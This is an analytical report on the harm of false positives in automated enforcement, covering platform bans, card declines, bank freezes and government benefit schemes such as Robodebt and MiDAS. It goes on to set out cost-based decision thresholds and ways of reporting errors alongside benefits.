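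Hours without access are only part of the harm in these cases. The Hansons stood to lose their customers and the work they had put into reaching them. Rodney faced an accusation that would have been damaging even if Meta had restored her accounts within the hour. A third user, an influencer, got an account back, lost it again days later over copyright and then recovered it a second time. Counting reversals would treat this user's two suspensions as two successes.

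More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. This shows how strongly people feel but not how many bans were wrongful, since some signatories may never have been banned and others may have been banned for breaking the rules.

Making accounts easier to recover also has dangers, because a thief can pose as the owner. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Measures of the harm from wrongful suspensions should also count accounts stolen this way.

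In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a bigger part in judging accounts and handling appeals. If the same kind of model does both, it may repeat its mistakes on appeal, so Meta's reversal rate could fall even if its decisions were no better.

Meta denies that AI is doing worse than people. A spokesman said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. If staff would have made 900 correct suspensions and 100 wrongful ones, the most natural reading of these figures is that the AI would make 990 correct ones and 87 wrongful ones, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. Both changes would be improvements, but the 13% cut in mistakes is far smaller than the cut of over 60% that Meta reported for adult sexual solicitation.

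Meta's claim doesn't include the number of mistakes the staff make, so nobody outside Meta can convert the 13% into a number of people. It is also unclear whether a violation the staff miss counts as a mistake, and whether the comparison covers suspended accounts or mostly removed posts.

The spokesman added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the five cases are not evidence against the new AI. But the comparison with human staff does not address their bans, because no human made the original decisions. The five users would need to know how often the older tools were wrong, how many other accounts those tools closed, and whether Meta has reviewed those closures.

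## Declined payments, frozen accounts and stopped benefits in fraud-blocking

When a platform closes an account by mistake, it holds all the records itself, but the records of a wrongly declined card payment are split among several companies. None of those companies can tell from its own records how much harm the mistake did.

### Who can decline a payment

A shopper's card details travel from the merchant to a payment processor, then over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. According to Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), the network calculates a risk score from hundreds of details and sends it to the bank, which applies its own rules and approves or refuses the payment. The merchant and the processor can also refuse it. Many online merchants do so because they generally bear the loss when somebody buys from them with a stolen card (Mattei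 and Inhofe, *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, 2024).

If the merchant's filter blocks an order, the bank may never learn that its customer tried to buy something. If the bank refuses the payment, the merchant often doesn't learn why. According to PYMNTS's *Only a Third of eCommerce Merchants Know if Fraud Caused a Failed Payment*, two-thirds of online merchants can't tell whether fraud caused a failed payment. The customer knows the payment was honest but usually doesn't know who refused it.

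False declines lower the payment success rate, the share of payments that go all the way through. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), more than half of the payments staff surveyed rated this figure as extremely important. But the rate also falls when a thief is blocked or a customer's account is empty. Aite-Novarica Group's *Greater collaboration will be key as merchants seek to balance fraud prevention* puts approval rates at 81% for online payments and more than 96% for payments in person. False declines explain part of that gap, but thieves' preference for buying online also contributes.

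### Where the big totals come from

Companies that sell fraud prevention like to quote the total value of false declines. The totals in circulation differ by a factor of 40.

| Total | Place and year | Payments covered | Basis | Sponsor or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $118 billion | US, 2014 | Mostly in shops | Panel of 3,200 consumers | Riskified |
| $443 billion | Forecast for 2021, probably US | Probably in shops and online | Study that surveyed 100 US merchants | ClearSale |
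| $11 billion | US, 2021 | Online | Phone survey of 207 US firms | Experian |
| $157 billion | US, 2023 | Online | Survey of 300 executives | Nuvei |

The sponsors all sell fraud prevention or payment services. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a large total helps them sell.

Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* explains that merchants couldn't say how many good orders they refused, so Javelin, which produced the $118 billion figure, asked shoppers instead. From their answers, Javelin estimated that 33 million American cardholders, or 15%, had at least one payment refused in 2014 because of suspected fraud, and that 127 million legitimate payments were refused for this reason in total.

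These numbers are hard to reconcile. They imply about $930 for each refused payment and about $3,600 for each person affected, yet roughly 60% of the people who had a payment refused put their total for the year below $250. The other 40% must then have averaged about $8,700 each. A panel of 3,200 people would include only about 480 who had been refused, so a few very large answers could account for most of the $118 billion. The shoppers also had to guess why they were refused, since banks seldom explain a refusal at the till.

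Most of the value of falsely declined payments was in physical shops. Javelin estimated false declines at 2.7% of store sales, or about $110 billion, while its percentages for online shopping imply only about $9 billion.

The $443 billion figure for false declines comes from Aite Group's *The E-Commerce Conundrum* (2019). ClearSale's *Why Reducing False Declines Are Critical to Increasing Sales, Customer Satisfaction* compares it with a forecast of $6.4 billion in losses to online fraud and concludes that false declines cost nearly 70 times as much. American online sales in 2021 came to about $960 billion, so if the $443 billion referred to online shopping in the United States, merchants would have wrongly refused almost one dollar for every two they took.

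The $443 billion figure for 2021 more likely continues an older series. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Aite estimated false declines by US card issuers at $264 billion in 2016 and expected $331 billion in 2018, counting payments in shops and online together. Growth of about 10% a year from 2018 gives $443 billion in 2021. If so, the "nearly 70 times" ratio compares false declines in shops and online with fraud that happened only online. The older estimates appeared in Aite Group's *Chargebacks and False Declines*, which drew on interviews with 35 executives. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Solving the Card Not Present false decline puzzle* repeated them as $264 million and $331 million, a thousand times too small.

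The claim that merchants lose 75 times as much to false declines as to fraud probably has the same origin. An article in The Paypers credits it to Aite Group in 2019, the year of the ClearSale study, and says "up to" 75 times. Riskified repeats the claim, although the study it sponsored gave a ratio of 13. DeCorte (2026), in *Chargeback Stats*, written for the dispute-handling company Chargebacks911, drops the "up to" and names no source. By October 2025, Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025) was presenting the ratio as the company's own finding.

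Even with matching figures, the ratio would be a poor test of a fraud filter, because it compares false declines with the fraud that got through. The hypothetical payment system from the start of this report blocks 900 frauds and 9,990 legitimate payments and misses 100 frauds. It wrongly blocks about 100 payments for each fraud it misses, but about 11 for each fraud it stops. If the filter missed only 10 frauds and still blocked 9,990 legitimate payments, the ratio would rise to about 1,000, so the better filter would look ten times worse.

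The $11 billion estimate is better supported. For *The E-Commerce Fraud Enigma*, Aite-Novarica Group telephoned fraud and payments executives at 207 large and midsize American online firms in May 2022. The average firm's false declines came to 1.16% of sales, and 1.16% of $960 billion in sales is $11 billion. Le (2022), in *The Financial Consequences of False Declines*, a post on the sponsor's blog, gives the same total but says that merchants unnecessarily reject 16% of sales, which would be about $154 billion. The 16% seems to be a misprint of 1.16%.

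Two other estimates for American online shopping are close to it. Javelin's figures for 2014 imply $9 billion, and Verifi, which Visa owns, quotes $8.6 billion for 2016 without a source. The $157 billion estimate from PYMNTS and Nuvei is the outlier, at about 14% of the $1.1 trillion that Americans spent online in 2023. Mattei and Inhofe surveyed 200 merchants in the United States and Britain that year and arrived at 1.51%.

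They also estimate $175 billion worldwide for 2024. That is 1.51% of all online sales, including sales between businesses, and it assumes that merchants in Brazil or Indonesia make mistakes at the same rate as large British and American ones. They put merchants' own losses to online fraud at $29 billion, a ratio of six to one. SEON gives $213 billion against $56 billion for 2025, or about four to one. When both sides of the comparison cover online sales worldwide, the ratio is therefore about four or six to one, rather than 75 to one.

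In the better surveys, American online merchants wrongly decline roughly 1% to 2.5% of their sales by value. These figures count the full price of the goods, but merchants lose less than that. If half the shoppers completed the purchase with another card, and the merchants would have kept 20% of the remaining sales as profit, the $11 billion of declined orders cost them about $1.1 billion in immediate profit. Fraud costs the merchant the goods themselves, so a dollar of fraud and a dollar of declined sales shouldn't go into the same ratio without first converting both to losses.

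### What merchants know about their own mistakes

Merchants seem to count their false positives more often than security teams do. Mattei and Inhofe found that 74% of American merchants and 61% of British ones track false declines as a key metric. The most common method is to look for customers whose payment succeeds on a second attempt. Other merchants count the customers who get in touch, or contact customers themselves. Among merchants that track false declines, 16% in the United States and 24% in Britain let some suspicious payments through to see whether a dispute follows. If they choose those payments at random, this is a form of random release.

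A merchant that looks only at second attempts and complaints misses everyone who gave up, and the survey results are consistent with that. When merchants estimated their own false decline rates, 53% said the rate was below 1% and 12% said it was 3% or higher. Mattei and Inhofe calculated the rates from data the merchants supplied and found that 34% were below 1% and 44% were above 3%.

Among merchants with more than $1 billion in annual sales, 81% had a rate below 3%, compared with about a quarter of smaller ones. Mattei and Inhofe suggest that large merchants have the staff and tools to study the problem. Large merchants may also know more of their customers, and a shopper with ten past orders is easier to recognize as honest.

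A bigger survey, the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), asked several hundred fraud professionals to estimate their "rate of false positives" on online orders, and 65% put it between 2% and 10%. These answers are hard to interpret because the question doesn't say what to divide by. If these merchants meant a share of all orders, they wrongly reject 20 to 100 orders in every 1,000. If they meant a share of the orders they reject, they wrongly reject only about 1 to 5 in every 1,000, since the average merchant in the survey rejects 5.2% of orders.

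An earlier survey by the same body did specify rejected orders. According to Riskified, 65% of merchants in 2015 believed that fewer than 5% of the orders they rejected were good, while the company's own data put the share of good orders at 66%. Riskified makes money by approving orders that merchants would have refused, so its 66% figure needs an outside check. But the gap is so wide that merchants could be far off even if Riskified is exaggerating.

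Surveys of executives are unreliable even on matters that leave a paper trail. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, merchants said that on average 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent, while Mattei and Inhofe put fraud at 0.31% of online sales. The first figure counts orders and the second counts money, but that should make the second figure higher, because thieves tend to buy expensive things. If merchants' reports of fraud can differ elevenfold between surveys, even though each case comes with a fee and a case number, their estimates of false declines need very wide margins of error.

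Central banks such as the European Central Bank publish regular figures on payment fraud, but these count frauds that succeeded, so they leave out wrongly refused payments.

Academic researchers have had better data but have usually studied how to reduce errors, not what they cost. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) describes a machine-learning model that used each card's past behaviour and was tested on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank. The model produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, a saving the paper values at €190,000. That figure uses the narrow formula described earlier, which counts only the bank's lost fees, so the saving to shops and customers may have been many times larger. The work is old for this field, but it shows that a bank can sometimes remove half its false positives without letting more fraud through.

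Most of the evidence on how customers respond to a declined payment is self-reported. In Javelin's survey, 32% of people who had a payment refused said they stopped shopping with that merchant, 26% said they bought less there, and 42% said it made no difference. The effect seems larger online, where two-thirds said they bought less or nothing after a refusal, compared with 54% in a shop or by telephone.

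Fiserv, a payments company, cites Signifyd's analysis of customer orders. Both companies sell fraud prevention. In the analysis, customers who had bought from a merchant at least three times placed 65% fewer orders after a false decline. Order records are better evidence than survey answers, but without a matched group of customers who had no decline, we can't tell how much of the drop the decline caused.

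### Frozen accounts

A shopper whose card is declined can often pay another way, but a person whose bank account is frozen may be unable to pay for anything. In the United States, a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), found that two banks had handled account freezes badly.

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for several states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of the cards, and cardholders reported the thefts. US law requires banks to investigate such reports. In the autumn of 2020, Bank of America instead began running them through an automated filter that looked for a simple set of warning signs. If a report matched, the bank could reject it and freeze the account, which cut the cardholder off from any remaining benefits.

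Cardholders sued, and in 2021 a federal judge in California ordered the bank to stop relying on the filter alone. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million. The CFPB expected the bank to pay its customers hundreds of millions of dollars more. It also required the bank to compensate people for the harm they suffered while locked out, in addition to repaying their money. Few organizations include that kind of harm when they assess their mistakes.

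In December 2022 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million customer accounts because an automated filter suspected a fraudulent deposit. The customers couldn't reach any of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks, which adds up to at least 14 million days without access.

The published figure of a million combines wrongful freezes with excessive ones, in the terms used for the invented security firm, so it isn't a count of false positives. The CFPB called the filter faulty, but it also objected that the bank could have handled a suspicious deposit without harming the customer, for example by holding only that deposit.

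The cost of the account freezes is equally hard to separate, because the order under which Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3.7 billion, including a $1.7 billion penalty, also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees. The bank told investors in 2017 that the CFPB was looking into the freezes, about five years before the public learned how many there had been.

### Stopped benefits and false debts

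Governments make the same kind of mistake, and the people affected have less money to fall back on. Three such cases, in Michigan, Australia and Britain, involved fixed rules or data matching, not machine learning.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and applied fixed rules. When a claim and the records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

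| Fraud decisions, October 2013 to August 2015 | Decisions | Share found wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

These results come from the state's own review. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage, when the state had rechecked only 22,427 of the automated decisions. Decisions with human involvement had a much lower error rate, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, a process that wrongly accuses 44 people in every 100 is terrible.

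Money from fraud penalties rose from about $3 million to about $69 million in little more than a year, which made the system look successful until the claimants' lawyers, a federal lawsuit and the state's auditor exposed its errors. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Neither sum includes the harm to people who lost their homes or went bankrupt while they waited.

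Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used data matching to compare the earnings people reported to the benefits agency with those their employers reported to the tax office. The agency pays benefits every fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total by 26.

Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing while out of work, but the scheme would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging was likely to produce a mismatch for anyone with irregular work, which is common among people who claim benefits. The agency then left claimants to find payslips from years before.

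The Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that a Robodebt debt based on income averaging alone was unlawful. By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the scheme had wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. The 433,000 were wrongly pursued because the government demanded money without evidence that they had been overpaid. Some of them probably had been, and nobody can say how many owed nothing.

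A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the government had expected the Robodebt scheme to save about A$4.8 billion, but that it cost about A$565 million more than it brought in. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Some of the harm can't be measured in money. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

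The British case was smaller and ended sooner. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to families who live in the UK. In 2025 it began matching claims against Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country and not come back. It expected to save £350 million over five years. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families.

The travel records were incomplete. A family could fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where the British authorities recorded no return, and a booking could look like a departure even if the family never travelled. In a trial, HMRC had compared the travel data with payroll records to see whether a parent was still working in Britain, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme.

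Journalists began reporting the mistakes in October 2025, starting with families in Northern Ireland. HMRC apologized, restored the payroll check and said it would write to people before stopping their money. Thousands of the families whose payments had stopped turned out to be entitled to them. The 23,500 figure is the number of suspensions, though it is sometimes quoted as the number of errors. Some of those parents had moved abroad.

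### Why some mistakes grew and others didn't

In the benefit cases, a mismatch between two records was enough to start a process that the person had to stop. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, Robodebt required people to produce old payslips, and HMRC stopped payments before hearing from the parent. A person who moved house, lost the letter or couldn't find the papers was still treated as guilty. The agencies recorded each penalty, debt or suspension as money recovered or saved.

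Changing what happened after a flag would have helped at least as much as better detection. If HMRC had written to families before suspending payments, an innocent family flagged by the same faulty travel data would have needed only a few minutes to answer a letter. Replacing the fixed rules with AI would leave the larger fault in place if the new system still suspended payments before asking families for an explanation.

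Each organization could also have discovered its errors early with little effort. Michigan could have had staff reinvestigate 200 of the software's first fraud decisions. With a true error rate of 85%, about 170 of them would have been wrong, making the problem obvious. Instead, the software kept making decisions for nearly two years. Robodebt lasted about four years, despite public complaints from the end of 2016. HMRC changed course within weeks of the first news reports.

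Like published security incidents, these cases can't show how often serious harm occurs, because filters that make few mistakes and let people correct them immediately don't lead to public inquiries. Most online merchants with more than $1 billion in sales keep their false declines below 3%, and two in five of the shoppers Javelin surveyed said that a refusal hadn't changed where they shopped. Many of those people may have lost only the time it took to find another card.

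## Setting the threshold for action and reporting errors beside benefits

A refused card payment may delay a shopper by five minutes, while a stopped benefit may leave a family unable to pay its rent. An organization that acts on the same degree of suspicion in both cases will be too cautious about refusing payments or too hasty in stopping benefits. The right threshold depends on how much a correct action saves and how much harm a wrongful one does.

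### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is a real threat, *B* the amount saved by acting against a real threat, and *C* the cost of acting against an innocent case. If the software acts on many cases with the same *p*, it saves an average of *p* × *B* per case and loses an average of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the saving is larger than the loss, which happens when

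*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If *B* and *C* are equal, it is 50%, and if a correct action prevents nine times as much harm as a wrongful one causes, it is 10%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version with a separate loss for each of the four outcomes. Medicine uses the same rule, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives by weighing the benefit of treating a sick person against the harm of treating a healthy one.

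The rule can justify acting against somebody who is probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a fraudulent payment gains $20, because the refusal may prevent further fraud, and a bank that refuses an honest one loses $20, because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is honest. For a $100 payment, refusing instead of approving therefore gains the bank $120 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $22 if the payment is honest.

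| Payment | *B* | *C* | Refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $20.20 | 40% |
| $100 | $120 | $22 | 15% |
| $1,000 | $1,020 | $40 | 4% |

On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent, even though 19 out of 20 such payments are honest. But the figures include only the bank's gains and losses. If the refusal also cost the customer $200, perhaps in a late fee and a lost booking, *C* would be $240 and the threshold would rise to 19%.

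Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used set of German loan data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to somebody who defaults and a cost of 1 to turning away somebody who would have repaid. But turning an applicant away doesn't change how much money the bank has, so the 1 is a profit the bank didn't make. Calling it a cost gives wrong totals, though the threshold for refusing a loan stays at a one in six chance of default, or 17%. If the bank also entered the 1 as a profit on each good loan, it would count the same money twice, and the threshold would rise to two in seven, or 29%.

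### When nobody knows what a mistake costs

The formula can't be solved without a value for *C*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a model that gives a patient a 40% risk of cancer. If nobody knows whether 40% is high or low, the model can't guide a decision, however accurate it is.

Any threshold for action implies a judgment about how bad mistakes are, even if the organization never states it. Acting at 80% makes sense only if a wrongful action does four times as much harm as a correct one prevents, and acting at 95% only if it does 19 times as much. Canale's simulation tested both thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging a system by its overall accuracy treats false positives and false negatives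 as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three research conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in more than half of the papers.

Language models that choose actions may fail to detect that the cost of an error is missing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models decisions with two possible errors. In half of the cases they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When they had to answer directly, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training for this task raised the figure to at least 93% for five of the six. Even when both costs were given, between a quarter and half of the untrained models' direct answers contradicted the probability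 the model had just stated. Larger models do better, but organizations that must keep their data on their own computers often rely on small ones.

### The invented firm's thresholds

The firm with 10,000 employees took 5,000 automatic actions, of which 4,500 were correct. Suppose the correct actions prevented 15 incidents that would have cost $100,000 each. The saving is $1.5 million, or about $333 per correct action.

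| Type of action | *C* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, at the average cost of an error | $509 | $333 | 60% |
| Ordinary device or account | $150 | $333 | 31% |
| Shared server | $36,030 | $333 | 99% |
| Shared server, if a correct action saves $50,000 | $36,030 | $50,000 | 42% |

If the firm used the 60% threshold for everything, it would make expensive mistakes by acting on too few laptop alerts and too many server alerts. If an alert about a laptop had a 45% chance of being real, the software would leave the laptop alone, even though acting would gain $67 on average. If an alert about a shared server had an 80% chance of being real, the software would isolate the server, at an average loss of about $6,900.

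The last two rows show how much depends on *B*. An intruder can do far more damage on a shared server than on a laptop, so the average saving of $333 is as misleading for servers as the average cost of $509 is for laptops. If the firm doesn't know whether correctly isolating a server saves $333 or $50,000, it can't decide whether to isolate one at 70%.

The figure of 15 incidents is also an estimate, since those incidents didn't happen. If the true number were 5, *B* would fall to $111 and the threshold for ordinary devices would rise to 57%. If it were 30, the threshold would be 18%. If the firm valued each of the 15 incidents at $4.99 million, IBM's average cost of a breach, the threshold would fall to about 1%. A team that wants to act more often can therefore justify it by choosing a larger *B*.

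The breach figure overstates *B* because most attacks that software stops would not have become full breaches. *B* is the difference between the result of acting now and what would have happened otherwise, which is often that an analyst handles the alert an hour later. If analysts would have caught 10 of the 15 incidents before any damage, only the other 5 count toward the software's benefit.

High precision doesn't show that a threshold is right either. The firm's 90% precision averages the obvious cases with the doubtful ones, while the threshold concerns the most doubtful cases on which the software acts. To check the threshold, the firm should investigate a sample of ordinary locks that scored just above 31%. If fewer than 31% of them turn out to be real threats, the threshold is too low.

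### Whether a score of 80% means 80%

The rule requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. Some detectors rank cases reliably from least to most suspicious but give scores that are too high. For example, only half of the cases scored at 90% may be real.

A score can also be right for the data the software was trained on and wrong where the software is used. Suppose a supplier trained the software on a batch of alerts in which half were attacks, but only one alert in 20 at the firm is an attack. Elkan proves how to convert the score, and the calculation is simple in odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of an attack are 19 times lower at the firm (1 to 19) than in the batch (1 to 1), so the odds for this alert fall to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. That is below the threshold for an ordinary device, so the software should leave it alone.

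The conversion assumes that attacks and harmless activity look the same at the firm as in the supplier's batch. Activity from the firm's backups and travelling sales staff may look nothing like the harmless activity in that batch, so the firm should still check the scores against its own investigated sample.

### When people disagree about the costs

A security chief and a sales director may never agree on what a wrongful lock costs. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Vickers and Elkin, offers doctors a way to compare tests without settling this kind of argument. The method uses a quantity called net benefit:

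net benefit = correct actions − (wrongful actions × exchange rate)

The exchange rate is *C* ÷ *B*, where *C* is the harm of one wrongful action and *B* is the good done by one correct action. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of 100 men who might need a biopsy for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. If doctors biopsy everyone, they find all 25 tumours and do 75 unnecessary biopsies. If they use a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy, they find 22 tumours and do 50 unnecessary biopsies. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one tumour, nine unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed tumour, so each counts as one-ninth of a missed tumour. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75 ÷ 9, or 16.7,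 and using the marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50 ÷ 9, or 16.4. The marker is slightly worse, even though it spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. For a doctor willing to do only five biopsies per tumour, each unnecessary biopsy counts as one-quarter of a missed tumour, and the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.25 for biopsying everyone.

A decision curve plots net benefit for every exchange rate that a reasonable person might choose. The same calculation works for the hypothetical payment system from the start of this report, which could be set to block either 90% of fraud and 1% of legitimate payments, or 70% of fraud and 0.2% of legitimate payments. The table gives net benefit in frauds stopped per million payments.

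| One missed fraud is as bad as | Strict filter | Looser filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrongful declines | 800 | 680 | 0 |
| 40 wrongful declines | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| 10 wrongful declines | −99 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 wrongful declines | −4,095 | −299 | 0 |

The looser filter is best for anyone who thinks a fraud is between about 3 and 40 times as bad as a wrongful decline, so someone who says 10 and someone who says 30 can choose the same filter.

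The table also shows why companies that bear different costs choose different filters. On a $200 payment, a missed fraud costs $200 to whoever bears it. A bank that counts only its lost fee, and assumes that half of the customers will pay with its card anyway, loses $1.75 on average from a wrongful decline. A missed fraud costs the bank 114 times as much, so it prefers the strict filter. A shop that would have made $40 on the sale, and keeps half of the customers it declines, loses $20 on average. A missed fraud costs the shop ten times as much, and the strict filter is worse for it than no filter.

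Somebody has to decide which exchange rates are reasonable before drawing the curve. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking about the extremes. Their hypothetical urologist would never biopsy a man with less than a 5% risk of an aggressive tumour, partly because the biopsy itself causes infection in about 4% of men. At a 20% risk, the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing one. The invented firm could ask how many innocent employees it would lock out to stop one stolen account. If the security chief says five and the sales director says one, their thresholds for locking an account are a 17% and a 50% chance that it is stolen. The software can handle alerts outside that range, where the two agree, and a person can decide the rest.

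*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule when the harm assigned to each kind of error is fixed but the probability is uncertain. Its software advises whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or to skip the order because the kidney may otherwise go to waste. The software makes a recommendation only if the whole uncertainty range around its estimated probability falls on one side of the threshold. On past records, it made a recommendation in 93.5% of cases and left the other 6.5% for separate review.

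Flores and colleagues also average the losses over the agreed range, so that two detectors can be ranked even when their curves cross. People can disagree about how to weight the exchange rates in that average too, including whether to weight them equally.

Outside medicine, I think the method's main weakness is who chooses the range. Doctors usually discuss a biopsy with the patient, who will bear the harm if it is unnecessary, but nobody consults a shopper about a bank's fraud filter. The firm can partly correct this if the people it asks include employees who have been locked out.

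### Making each mistake cheaper

Instead of arguing about *C*, an organization can reduce it. Each way of doing so has a different effect on speed.

| Change | What it does for an innocent target | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Locks that expire | Ends the harm without a call to the help desk | Nothing at first, but an intruder gets back in if nobody has checked by then |
| Narrower actions, such as blocking one program | Leaves the rest of the machine or account working | Nothing at first, but a second action comes later if the threat has spread |
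| Exempt systems | Removes the risk of a wrongful action | All the time a person takes to notice and respond |
| Human approval for costly targets | Lets a person stop the mistake | The wait for the approver, including during real attacks |
| Faster reversal | Shortens the harm | Nothing, but a thief may use the same route |

An ordinary lock costs the firm $150, for two hours of lost work and half an hour of help desk time. If the lock expired after 30 minutes and the employee waited it out, it would cost $30, and the threshold would fall from 31% to 8%. But in Kohgadai's survey, the average alert waited 55 minutes before anyone picked it up, so many of these locks would expire before an analyst looked at the alert. The firm would have to move those alerts to the front of the queue. It could avoid this problem by restoring access faster instead. If the help desk did so in half an hour instead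 of two hours, *C* would be $60 and the threshold 15%.

With a lower threshold, the software acts more often and makes more mistakes. If wrongful locks rose from 495 to 1,500 a year but each cost $30 instead of about $150, the total cost would fall from about $74,000 to $45,000. The system would look three times worse if only the errors were counted.

Without human approval, the firm chooses the better of acting and not acting, and its expected loss is the smaller of *p* × *B* (from not acting) and (1 − *p*) × *C* (from acting). A human check that always finds the right answer removes that loss, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. At $60 an hour, a 75-minute investigation costs $75. For an ordinary device, that is worthwhile only if the probability of a real threat is between about 23% and 50%. For a shared server, it is worthwhile between about 23% and 99.8%, even if a correct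 isolation saves only $333.

Waiting for the check also gives a real intruder more time. Suppose the alert about a server has an 80% chance of being real. Isolating the server immediately costs an average of $7,206 in wrongful disruption, which is 20% of $36,030. Investigating first costs $75 plus 80% of whatever extra damage an intruder does during the wait. The firm should therefore investigate first unless that damage would exceed about $8,900. If the alert suggests that somebody is encrypting the server, the damage could easily be greater, and the software should isolate it at once. If the alert suggests only an odd login, a person should investigate first.

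Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study systems in which software dismisses cases below a lower threshold, acts on those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. In their simulations, extra review brings diminishing gains beyond a certain point. But they assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and the measure they maximize counts only the real cases found. Raising the upper threshold can't change that number, because the reviewers would find the same cases, but it does prevent wrongful actions. An organization that copies the method should therefore count wrongful actions as well.

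When a mistake could take away somebody's income or home, an organization shouldn't rely on putting a price on the mistake. It can ask the person first, as HMRC decided to do with child benefit. Stopping a payment a few weeks late costs little, since the government can usually try to recover the money later.

### A one-page report

Organizations can make the harm from errors hard to overlook by printing an error measure next to every benefit they report. The invented firm's page might look like this, assuming each automatic action saves an analyst half an hour.

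| Benefit | Error measure |
|---|---|
| Median time to respond to real attacks: 4 minutes | Precision: 90% (range 88% to 92%) |
| Incidents prevented: 15 (range 5 to 30) | Times an employee wrongly lost access: 1,495, two with lasting harm |
| Analysts' time saved: 2,500 hours | Time lost to errors: 4,240 hours |
| Value of incidents prevented: $1.5 million | Cost of errors: $254,400 (range $90,000 to $424,000) |
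| | Time to undo an error: median 2 hours, longest 3 hours |

The software took up more of the staff's time than it saved, which the left-hand column alone doesn't show. It is still worth having, because preventing incidents was worth about six times what the errors cost. The page also shows what needs fixing. Without the five wrongly isolated servers, errors would have taken up about 1,240 hours, half of what the software saved.

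The benefit and error columns must cover the same actions over the same period. The response time should leave out locks on innocent accounts. The firm should also state how many real attacks the software missed, because the software could improve every figure in the error column by doing less. Errors on servers and mass lockouts from a single fault need their own lines.

### Precedents in software and health care

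Software developers already report speed and errors together. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has spent over a decade studying how teams release software. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) lists its five measures. Three concern speed: how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, and how long it takes to recover from a failed one. The other two concern instability: the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned work after an incident. DORA (2026) describes teams as high-performing only if they combine high speed with low instability.

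The share of releases that need repair resembles the share of automatic actions that are wrongful, and recovery time resembles the time to undo an error. These software measures took years to define. Harvey (2026) reports in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics* that the first study, in 2014, left failed changes out of its definition of performance because they didn't correlate well with the other measures. Until 2023, recovery time also covered both failures caused by a team's own changes and outside failures, such as a data centre losing power. A security team similarly needs to separate downtime caused by an attack from downtime caused by its own wrongful response.

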